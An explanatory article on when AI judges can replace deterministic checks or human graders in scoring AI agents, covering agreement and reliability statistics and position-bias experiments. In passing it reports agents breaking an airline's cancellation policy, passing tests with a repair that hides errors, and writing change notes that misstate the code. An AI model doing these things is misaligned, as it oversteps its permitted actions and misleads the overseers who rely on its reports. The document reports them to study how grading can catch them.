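# When AI judges can be trusted to grade other AI agents' work

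## Two ways to grade an agent, and what it takes to swap one for the other

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. It can search files, run programs, query a database or send a message, then read the result and choose its next step. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and do research. Anyone who builds, buys or trains an agent needs to know how often its work is right, but most agents produce far more work than people can read, so a second system grades it. That system may be a deterministic check, a program that always returns the same verdict on the same work, such as a test suite. Or it may be an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade another system's output. Developers also call an AI judge a model-based grader or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

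Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, separates two things a grader can look at, the trajectory and the outcome. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) includes in it the agent's plans, every tool call with its result, the reasoning in between and the final output. The outcome is the state the attempt leaves behind. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Deterministic checks mostly inspect outcomes and judges mostly read trajectories, though neither is limited to that.

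A deterministic check can be elaborate. In *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, each of the 82 tasks has its own grading program, on average 379 lines of Python that inspect the files the agent left. Results can still vary with a deterministic grader, because agents behave differently from run to run. *AgentRewind* ran each agent three times from scratch, and all three verdicts matched on 49% to 90% of tasks, depending on the set-up.

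### One bug, three repairs

Suppose a web shop's checkout page crashes when the basket is empty, because the program divides the delivery cost by the number of items, which is zero. An agent has to fix the crash and write the maintainer a short note on what was wrong. The shop has one test for this bug, which opens an empty basket and checks that the total is 0.

That test runs the code, and if the page still crashes, the agent fails, however fluently it explains its work. Running the shop's older tests as well shows whether the repair broke anything they cover.

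Suppose three agents attempt the repair. Agent A skips the division when the basket is empty. Agent B wraps the whole calculation in a catch-all that returns 0 after any error, so a customer whose item has no listed price now pays nothing. Agent C shows the words "Your basket is empty" in place of a total, which is a sensible repair. A and B pass the tests, and C fails. A fuller test suite would catch B only if someone had thought of missing prices. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) makes the general point that a test checks behaviour somebody has encoded, so a repair can pass every test while breaking a rule nobody wrote down.

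The tests also don't check the note. Agent A could fix the division but tell the maintainer that the tax table was out of date. This kind of mismatch is called message-code inconsistency, and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) looks for it in the descriptions that coding agents attach to their own changes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had project maintainers review agent-written fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025, so the share may well differ now. The agents also had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor would. Even so, passing the tests clearly did not mean that a fix was good enough to use.

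A judge can assess some of what the test doesn't. It can identify other errors that the catch-all in B's change will hide, accept C's repair, and compare A's note with A's code. It can also miss all of this. A judge without tools can't run the code, and the confident note may sway it. Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible and model graders where necessary.

### Three formats for a judge

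*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name and described the formats that most later work builds on.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one request and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This works well for ranking agents, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. And a win doesn't mean the answer is good, since agent B's repair would beat one that still crashed.

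In single-answer grading, the judge gives one piece of work a score or a pass. This is cheaper than pairwise comparison and addresses what a developer often wants to know. Zheng and colleagues warned that these scores are likely to change more than pairwise preferences do when the judge model changes. Giving the judge a reference solution can help it catch wrong answers. On ten maths questions, their GPT-4 judge accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 gradings with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 when it also had a correct solution. GPT-4 is several generations old, so those counts are no guide to current judges, but the practice of supplying a reference has continued.

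The remaining format is the rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. For the shop, the criteria might be that the change handles an empty basket, that other errors still surface, and that the note names the division as the cause. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), which grades code changes without running them, identifies over-specific criteria as the main reason that correct changes get low marks. It advises accepting the required logic "somewhere in the diff" unless the task names a place. A rubric that required a total of 0 would fail agent C, just as the test did.

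Rubrics can get long. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law exams, the judge scores ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result down to formalities, and the weighted scores add up to 100 points. Anthropic suggests grading each dimension in a separate judge call and letting the judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't have to invent a verdict.

### The oracle problem

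Software testers faced a version of this problem long before language models. They call whatever distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the difficulty of getting one. It is easy to run a program on an input but often hard to know what it should have produced. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. Grading that answer requires knowing that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule is public, but for most real programs nobody has worked out the right answers in advance.

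Builders of agent benchmarks avoid the problem by attaching a gold outcome to each task, such as the state the database should be in at the end. A deployed service has no gold outcomes, because nobody knows beforehand how each customer's request should turn out. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a judge grades the runs instead. In a simulated airline service, a customer asks to cancel a booking that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The run fails the comparison with the gold database, but the judge passes it after reading the transcript.

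Mughal and Bilal point out that "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is reached, but not what gives it authority. A judge may rely on a written specification, on criteria a person supplied, or only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed used no specification. Two verdicts can therefore look identical even though only one is based on something we can cite if someone objects.

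### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is how consistently a grader gives the same verdict under the same conditions, and validity is how well its verdicts measure what they are meant to measure. A grader that passes everything is perfectly reliable but useless. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini (a small model from April 2025), gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of 2,160 customer-service runs but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on 56.2%.

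A test's validity depends on the question it is used to answer. The shop's test is a valid way to check whether an empty basket crashes the page, but it doesn't measure whether the note is true.

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts they take as correct, which usually come from experts or from how the task was built. Gold labels stand in for ground truth, which Barr and colleagues define as an oracle that always gives the right answer. They add that nobody can know ground truth outside trivial cases. Measured against gold labels, a grader can err by accepting wrong work (a false pass) or rejecting correct work (a false fail). Testers call an oracle sound if it never commits a false pass and complete if it never commits a false fail, and in general no oracle is both.

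The percentages below show how Im's GPT-4.1-mini judge graded whether the agent handled the request correctly. They are shares of all runs, estimated by Im from 120 runs that two people had labelled. The shares of correct passes and correct fails were calculated by subtraction.

| | Work is right | Work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | Correct pass: 55.0% | False pass: 39.9% |
| **Grader fails it** | False fail: 1.8% | Correct fail: 3.3% |

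A "false-pass rate" can be a share of all runs or a share of the wrong runs. This judge falsely passed 40% of all runs, but only 43% of runs were wrong, so it passed about 92% of the wrong ones. It agreed with the human labels on 58.4% of runs, slightly more than the 56.8% it would have scored by passing every run.

The two errors determine what a judge does to an agent's score. Let p be the share of an agent's runs that are truly right, f the share of right runs that the judge fails, and q the share of wrong runs that it passes. Then

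observed pass rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)q.

With the values from the table, an agent that is right 50% of the time would score 94.6%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 95.0%. The better agent still scores higher if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for both, but a real difference of ten points has shrunk to less than half a point. Slight leniency towards the weaker agent would reverse the order.

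### Four things "substitute" could mean

Whether a judge can replace a deterministic check or a human grader depends on what the grades are for, and a judge can do well for one purpose and badly for another. If the grades are used to block bad refunds one at a time, the judge has to give the same verdict on each run as the grader it replaces. If they are used to choose among agents, it only has to rank the agents the same way. For a published success rate, it has to produce the same average, and for a release decision, it has to lead to the same decision, even if individual grades differ.

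*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measures three of the four on the same data. Five judges re-graded 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. These are chat answers, not agent trajectories, but the same reasoning applies. For verdicts, the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For rankings, it correlates the judge's order of nine systems with the order from human votes, and the correlation can be converted into the number of pairs, out of 36, that the judge reverses. For decisions, it uses the 23 pairs of systems where the human votes clearly favour one side.

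| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Human conclusion reached, of 23 | Identical verdict in three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7 | 81% |

Flash-Lite gave the same verdicts every time it was rerun and ranked the systems almost exactly as people did, even though it often disagreed with the human vote on individual contests. Each contest carries one vote from one user, so even an excellent judge would often disagree with it. The rankings can still match because errors that affect all systems alike mostly cancel over the hundred or so contests per pair. Errors that favour particular systems don't cancel, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models compared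 with human voters. It reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and got half of those wrong. The two larger Claude models did worse than Haiku, which shows that their preferences are further from those of Arena voters but not whether their verdicts are poorer.

The fourth meaning, the same average, can hold without the others, and others can hold without it. On 45 exam solutions in BenGER, the GPT-5.4-mini judge's average score came within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average on the 100-point scale. Its score for a single solution was off by 10.8 points on average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts reached a kappa of 0.60. The overshoots and undershoots cancelled out, which helps whoever publishes the average but not a student marked just below a pass. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, with their highest and lowest marks for one solution 23.9 points apart on average.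 Nagl and colleagues then added five more judges. The six differed in strictness, so their averages differed, but they ranked the twelve competing AI systems in nearly the same order.

Correlation is often reported as evidence that a judge works, but it has the same weakness. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, including GPT-4.5 and Llama 3 70B. Of these, 36 gave scores that rose and fell closely with human scores, but only 27 of those also matched people on kappa.

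### Where people stand

One view is that a judge is good enough wherever it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues made this case for GPT-4 in 2023, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a formal test. The 18 models tested passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. Others want judges only to advise. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the records that agents leave behind, keeps its judge optional and denies that a prompted model is an "accountability authority". A more statistical camp treats the judge as a cheap but biased instrument and corrects the bias with a modest number of gold labels. Omar and colleagues point out that this does not settle whether the judge may replace a person. Still others object to treating deterministic checks as a gold standard. OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source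 projects can be overly strict because their writers meant them to validate one specific change, which is why agent C failed.

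## What reliability coefficients say about a judge

Researchers who test AI judges borrow most of their measures from psychology, which used them for exams and human raters. These measures are coefficients, single numbers with a maximum of 1. Some measure how closely two graders agree. Others measure how strongly scores on a checklist's criteria correlate with one another. Developers can compute this second kind from the judge's verdicts without gold labels. That takes almost no work, and it's easy to mistake the result for a measure of the judge.

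### Agreement between two graders

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would match if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned its passes at random. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 runs are good and a judge passes all 100. The judge matches the gold labels on 90 runs, an agreement rate of 0.9. Chance agreement is the product of the two pass rates (0.9 × 1 = 0.9) plus the product of the two fail rates (0.1 × 0 = 0), which is also 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, which is fair because the judge found none of the ten bad runs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) object to plain agreement rates in *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges, because these rates don't correct for chance agreement.

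Kappa also depends on how common each label is. For example, a judge that passes 90% of good runs and fails 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the runs are good, 0.59 if 90% are good, and 0.24 if 98% are good. The judge agrees with the gold labels on 90% of runs in all three cases. But chance agreement rises as one label becomes more common, so the same error rate lowers kappa more. It therefore makes little sense to compare a kappa measured on an agent that fails often with one measured on an agent that rarely fails.

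This happened with the two human graders who labelled customer-service runs for Im. On whether the agent had followed company policy, they first agreed on 65.0% of 120 runs, with a kappa of 0.317. After they narrowed the criterion, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell to 0.306 because both graders now answered "yes" most of the time. Im had planned for this and also computed Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two graders' pass rates. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

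AC1 suits two careful people grading mostly good work, but it can be misleadingly high for a careless judge. For the judge that passed all 100 runs, π is 0.95 and chance agreement is 0.095, so AC1 is 0.89. The false-pass rate is a better measure for anyone worried about false passes.

Kappa measures agreement between a pair of graders, so its value depends on the pair. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers about codebases five times, and kappa between the repeats averaged 0.983. Kappa between different judges was lower, at 0.837 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and 0.746 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. None of these figures involves a gold label. Judges may agree because they share a mistake, and a judge that disagrees with the rest may be the only one that is right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026),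 four judges graded 517 coding attempts. DeepSeek made the best decisions but had the lowest average kappa with the other judges, at 0.39 compared with 0.41 to 0.48, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Expected disagreement is the disagreement we would get if we pooled all the graders' labels and paired them at random. Alpha can be calculated even when some grades are missing, and the user can weight disagreements by size, so that a 7 against an 8 counts for less than a 2 against an 8. Alpha is useful for checking whether a group of human raters agrees well enough to supply gold labels. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) used it on its human raters and, by convention, counts values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial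 agreement. For the judge that passes everything, alpha is about −0.05, because the pooled pass rate of 95% implies 9.5% disagreement by chance, slightly less than the 10% observed.

### Scores on a scale

When graders give scores, many researchers turn to the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the pieces of work. There are several versions, and two of them can give very different results on the same scores:

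ICC for consistency = W / (W + E)

ICC for absolute agreement = W / (W + J + E)

W is the variance between pieces of work, J is the variance between judges' average scores, and E is the variance left over. Suppose one judge gives four repairs 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The judges rank the repairs identically, so the ICC for consistency is 1. But the second judge always gives two points less, so the ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.45. Consistency is enough for ranking agents, but a shop that accepts any repair scoring 6 or more needs absolute agreement, because the first judge would accept all four repairs and the second only two.

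*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) had four AI judges rate responses that human experts had also rated. For empathy and helpfulness, the ICC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 for consistency, but from 0.29 to 0.74 for absolute agreement. If a paper reports an ICC without naming the version, readers can't tell whether the judges ranked the work differently or just differed in severity.

An ICC can also compare a judge's own scores across repeated trials. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 trials per question. Values below 0.60 conventionally count as "poor to moderate", and a high value here shows only that the judge scores consistently. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses both the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha to compare judges with human raters. Those comparisons are evidence about validity, to the extent that the human scores are right.

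### Agreement among the criteria

Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, needs only one grader. It measures internal consistency, meaning how far the items on a test or the criteria in a rubric rise and fall together:

Cronbach's alpha = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the criteria's variances / variance of the total score).

K is the number of criteria. If each criterion is scored yes or no, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet it. With that substitution, the coefficient is called KR-20, after formula 20 in Kuder and Richardson's 1937 paper.

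If each of ten criteria is met by half the answers, each has a variance of 0.25, and their variances add up to 2.5. If the criteria are unrelated, the total score also has a variance of 2.5, and KR-20 is 0. If every answer meets either all ten criteria or none, the total score has a variance of 25, and KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/25) = 1.

Exam boards use these coefficients to check whether adding up the items makes sense, and rubric writers can do the same. A low value may mean that the criteria cover separate skills, such as making a repair that works and writing an honest note about it, which a single total mixes together. In that case the judge isn't at fault, and the rubric isn't necessarily at fault either.

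### Why one judge under one prompt has no variance of its own

Generalizability theory treats these coefficients as special cases of one method. It splits the variance of scores by source. If several judges apply several criteria to many answers, then

total variance = answers + criteria + judges + interactions + residual.

Generalizability theory calls each set of measurement conditions, such as the judges or the criteria, a facet. An interaction is variance that arises only from a combination, for instance when one judge is lenient on only one criterion. The user decides which variance is signal and which is error, then computes the signal's share of the two combined. The ICC for absolute agreement does this for answers scored by several judges, and Cronbach's alpha does it for answers scored on several criteria.

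The method can only estimate the variance of something that varies in the data. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, applies this to a common set-up, in which one judge under one prompt grades a bank of answers against a checklist. The verdicts form a table with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. Comparing rows gives the variance between answers, comparing columns gives the variance between criteria, and the rest is the residual. The judge's variance can't be estimated because there is no second judge or prompt to compare with the first.

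The table mixes the judge's errors with the other sources of variation. If the judge grades fluent answers too leniently on every criterion, those answers get higher totals, and the answers appear to differ more in quality. If it misreads one criterion in every answer, that criterion appears easier or harder than it is. Isolated errors end up in the residual. A perfect judge grading a different set of answers could produce the same table, so no formula applied to the table can distinguish the two cases.

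### An error-free grader with the same coefficient

Zhu tested this on 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu built each answer from a random subset of its question's claims. 65% of the time, Zhu replaced a missing claim with a sentence written to say something else on the same sub-topic, and otherwise added nothing. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every claim.

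One answer, on how a refrigerator works, contained five of the ten claims it was graded on. It also said that evaporation releases heat into the interior, which is backwards, and the judge correctly gave no credit for that. But the judge gave credit for a claim about an expansion valve, which the answer never mentions, so the total was 6 instead of 5.

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025. It returned ten readable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers, and 85 of those 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of the claims that were there.

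KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. A flawless grader would therefore get about the same value, so 0.52 shouldn't be read as the judge's reliability. The value comes mostly from how Zhu built the answers. Each claim is present in about 55% of them, so the criteria's variances sum to about 2.47, and the variance of the gold totals is 4.67. With these variances, the KR-20 formula gives 0.52 without using any of the judge's verdicts.

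The near-perfect match is partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the gold verdicts at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The real judge's errors were clustered, with 46 of the 85 in three questions, and the clustering pushed the coefficient back up. So a judge's mistakes can lower KR-20 or raise it, depending on where they fall. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients is also wide, from −0.073 to +0.074, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of judge error.

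Zhu then simulated banks of answers to separate the two influences. Each simulated answer had its own chance of containing any given claim, drawn from a range centred on 50%. With a spread of 0, every answer had a 50% chance, and with a spread of 0.8, the chances ran from 10% to 90%. The table gives the average KR-20.

| Spread of the answers | No judge error | 4.72% error | 10% error | 20% error | 30% error |
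|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

At the error rate measured for Haiku, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which answers are graded. A judge with 20% error on a varied bank of answers scores 0.46, about the same as a judge with 10% error on a narrower one. Psychologists call this effect range restriction. An exam can't reliably separate students who all know the same amount, however well the examiner marks it. Similarly, a team that tests its judge on runs from one strong agent may see low coefficients simply because the runs are all about equally good.

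### Two numbers that look like the chance of a correct decision

Many teams use a judge as a gate, passing work that meets, say, five of ten criteria, and want to know how often the pass-or-fail decisions are right. Two statistics from exam research appear to estimate this, and both use only the judge's verdicts.

One is the dependability index, written Φ(λ), where λ is the pass mark as a share of the criteria. It is roughly

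Φ(λ) = average squared distance of true scores from λ / average squared distance of observed scores from λ.

An answer's true score here is the average it would get over many sets of criteria. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5, every answer has a true score of 0.7, and the observed scores are 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Every answer passes, as it should. The top of the fraction is 0.04, the bottom is the average of 0.01 and 0.09, which is 0.05, and the index is 0.8. The index is below 1 even though every decision is correct, because it measures how far scores are from the pass mark rather than how many decisions are correct.

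The other statistic, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates the probability that an answer's result on the ten criteria falls on the same side of the pass mark as its true score. The method treats the ten criteria as a random sample from a much larger pool that the rubric might have used, and defines the true score as the share of that pool the answer meets. An answer that meets 45% of the pool should fail at a pass mark of five out of ten, but it would meet at least five criteria and pass in about half of all random draws of ten, even if the grader made no mistakes. Counting such a pass as an error makes sense for a licensing exam, where a candidate may fairly ask whether a different exam paper would have given a different result. But a developer checking a judge wants to know whether it applied the actual ten criteria correctly.

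Zhu computed both on the judge's verdicts and on the gold verdicts at four pass marks.

| Pass mark, of 10 | Judge's decisions that match gold | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), gold | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

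Neither statistic measures how often decisions are correct, because the gold verdicts, which are correct by definition, score at most 0.85. At a pass mark of four, the judge scores higher than the gold verdicts on both statistics, though it cannot be more accurate than they are. Both statistics understate the judge's accuracy on this bank, but they could overstate it in other cases. In a further simulation, Zhu removed the sampling of criteria and gave the judge a stable view of quality that differed from gold. The judge's accuracy was 0.03 to 0.08 higher when measured against that view than against gold.

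### Gold labels or a second wording

Zhu recommends computing each statistic a second time on gold labels and printing the two values side by side. If the gold labels, which represent a flawless grader, give the same value, that value doesn't describe the judge. The check adds one line of code but requires gold labels, and a team that has them can count the judge's errors directly. Zhu recommends doing that too, separately for each line of the checklist. On the science answers, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could use the counts to find which lines to rewrite.

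For teams without gold labels, Zhu proposes having the judge grade the same answers under several wordings of the prompt, so that the variance due to the judge can be estimated. Rerunning one wording isn't a substitute. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge returned identical scores on both runs, and the resulting coefficient of 1.000 would have been the same for a judge with no understanding of science. In simulation, three wordings revealed how much a judge's scores depend on the wording, even for a judge that always repeats its scores when the wording stays the same. But the estimate was rough, and in single simulated studies of that judge the reliability coefficient ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99. A judge could also still be wrong in the same way under every prompt.

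The study used one judge and one bank, and graded each answer once. The answers to a question repeat the same sentences word for word, so the task is closer to spotting a sentence than to assessing an argument, and a realistic rubric would probably produce an error rate above 4.72%. Counting the 30 answers without readable verdicts as wrong decisions would lower accuracy at a pass mark of five from 0.93 to 0.80. These limits affect the numbers and how far they carry over to other judges, but not the argument about variance, which follows from the design and holds for any judge.

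### What the borrowed tools can support

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do vary the prompt. Item response theory comes from exams, where it models the chance of a right answer from a student's ability and a question's difficulty. Here the piece of work takes the student's place and each wording of the prompt takes the place of a question. The chance that a judge under wording p gives a piece of work a score of at least k is

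1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

In this formula, θ is the quality of the work, b is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more under that wording, and a is how sharply the wording separates good work from bad. The related many-facet Rasch model adds a term for each rater's severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied it to 17 open-weight judges.

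Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They measured how much each judge's behaviour changed between versions and counted less than 10% as acceptable. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, the figure was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both models graded the same summaries, so the difference comes from the judges and could help someone choose between them. However, the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

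Their other measure, marginal reliability, is harder to interpret. It is the variance of estimated quality divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty of the estimates. Choi and colleagues take a value below 0.7 to mean that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu disputes this because the variance of quality depends on the samples, as it does with KR-20. The published results support Zhu. GPT-4o's marginal reliability was 0.92 for the relevance of summaries but 0.48 for whether chat replies were understandable. None of the seven judges got above 0.53 on that yes-or-no criterion. It seems more likely that this task can't separate the replies than that all seven models lack the ability to judge. Marginal reliability also depends on the rating scale. When the scale for the naturalness of replies had five points instead of three, every judge went from 0.87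 or less to 0.91 or more.

A high reliability coefficient doesn't guarantee that a judge agrees with people either. On images, the judges' marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. They ranked the images consistently, but by something other than what people valued. Choi and colleagues call this a validity gap.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compares Cronbach's alpha across four judges on a single benchmark. Zhu notes that the questions can't explain the differences, because all four judges graded the same benchmark. The differences show that some judges' scores are more internally consistent than others', but not that those judges are more accurate, since clustered errors can raise alpha.

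*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet for judges, like the one that comes with a measuring instrument. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness, and the datasheet records the equivalent for a judge, which is a preference between two empty or identical answers. It also records how readily the judge declares a tie and how often it detects a real difference, using a series of answers that each contain one more required element than the last. The first version of the paper reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all small or mid-sized open-weight models. Instructing the larger Qwen model to declare ties more readily removed every false preference between equally good answers, but did not make the model more perceptive. It still detected differences of five elements, but now declared ties between answers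 that differed by one.

A later version of the paper reports tests of three newer judges on 96 small programming tasks. Each task had two working programs, written differently, and a faulty one. A separate program checked all three on every permitted input. None of the judges ever preferred one working program over the other. Under a neutral instruction, Qwen3.8-flash-next picked the working program over the faulty one in 96% of comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 100%.

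Usami and colleagues built each comparison to have a known right answer, so they can attribute these results to the judge. A coefficient based only on verdicts can't support that attribution. Their conclusions apply only to the comparisons they built. Zero errors in 96 trials is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, and short programs with a known set of inputs are much simpler than an agent's trajectory. Usami and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for human preferences or for all judges.

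Chou's *AI-as-a-Judge for Software Quality Assessment* (2026) is closer to the work of coding agents. According to Im, Chou found that AI judges of code quality had intraclass correlations of 0.457 to 0.565 and that the attitude conveyed in the prompt affected their scores, and concluded that the judges weren't interchangeable. That conclusion is sound for the code and prompts in the study, because the judges themselves varied. A team can't swap one of those judges for another and expect the same scores, though one of them may still track code quality well even if the others don't. A coefficient of 0.5 on this code also isn't necessarily worse than 0.7 on a more varied collection. If the judges differ mainly in severity, adjusting the pass mark for each would remove much of the disagreement, but if they rank the code differently, only gold labels can show which judge to keep.

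## Controlled experiments on answer order and authorship

Controlled experiments can show that an error comes from the judge. The experimenter holds the quality of the work fixed, varies one feature that shouldn't matter, and checks whether the verdict changes. If a judge prefers one repair to another but reverses its verdict when they appear in the opposite order, the repairs themselves can't explain the reversal.

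Ordinary grading data rarely supports this kind of conclusion. Suppose long answers win most of a judge's comparisons. The judge may be rewarding length, or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that no amount of comparison data alone can separate the two explanations. Separating them requires an assumption, some trusted labels or a designed experiment. Order is the easiest feature to experiment on because an experimenter can show the judge the same pair of answers in both orders. Changing an answer's length means rewriting it, which may also change its quality. Authorship is harder still, because an experimenter can't change which model wrote an answer while keeping the text the same.

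### The swap test

Experimenters test for position bias by showing the judge two answers, then swapping them and asking again. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of similar answers, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 chat questions twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

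"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports that Claude-v1, acting as a judge, favoured the first position on 75.0% of pairs. After the two assistants in the prompt were renamed, it favoured the first position on only 11.2% and the second on 28.7%. Much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Claude-v1 is long out of date, but a swap test today still needs to vary names and positions separately.

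In 2024, Shi and colleagues systematically studied position bias. They measured how often a judge's verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places (position consistency) and how strongly the judge favours one position over the other (preference fairness). According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they found the bias strongest when the two answers were close in quality.

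A standard model of paired comparisons predicts this. It gives each answer a quality score q and adds a term d for the advantage of being shown first:

chance that the answer shown first wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q₁ − q₂ + d))).

When d = 0.5, two equally good answers each win 62% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second. An answer that is better by 3 units wins 97% of the time when shown first and 92% when shown second. The same bias therefore changes the win rate by 24 points for the equally good pair but by only 5 for the unequal one. *DIAL* (2026) uses a model of this kind to estimate the order effect of several judges and remove it before comparing their preferences with people's.

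### Twenty-one judges in spring 2026

Norman and colleagues ran the swap test on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which chat answers people preferred, JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. They measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for the answer shown first, across both orders. A judge that always picks the same position scores 0.5.

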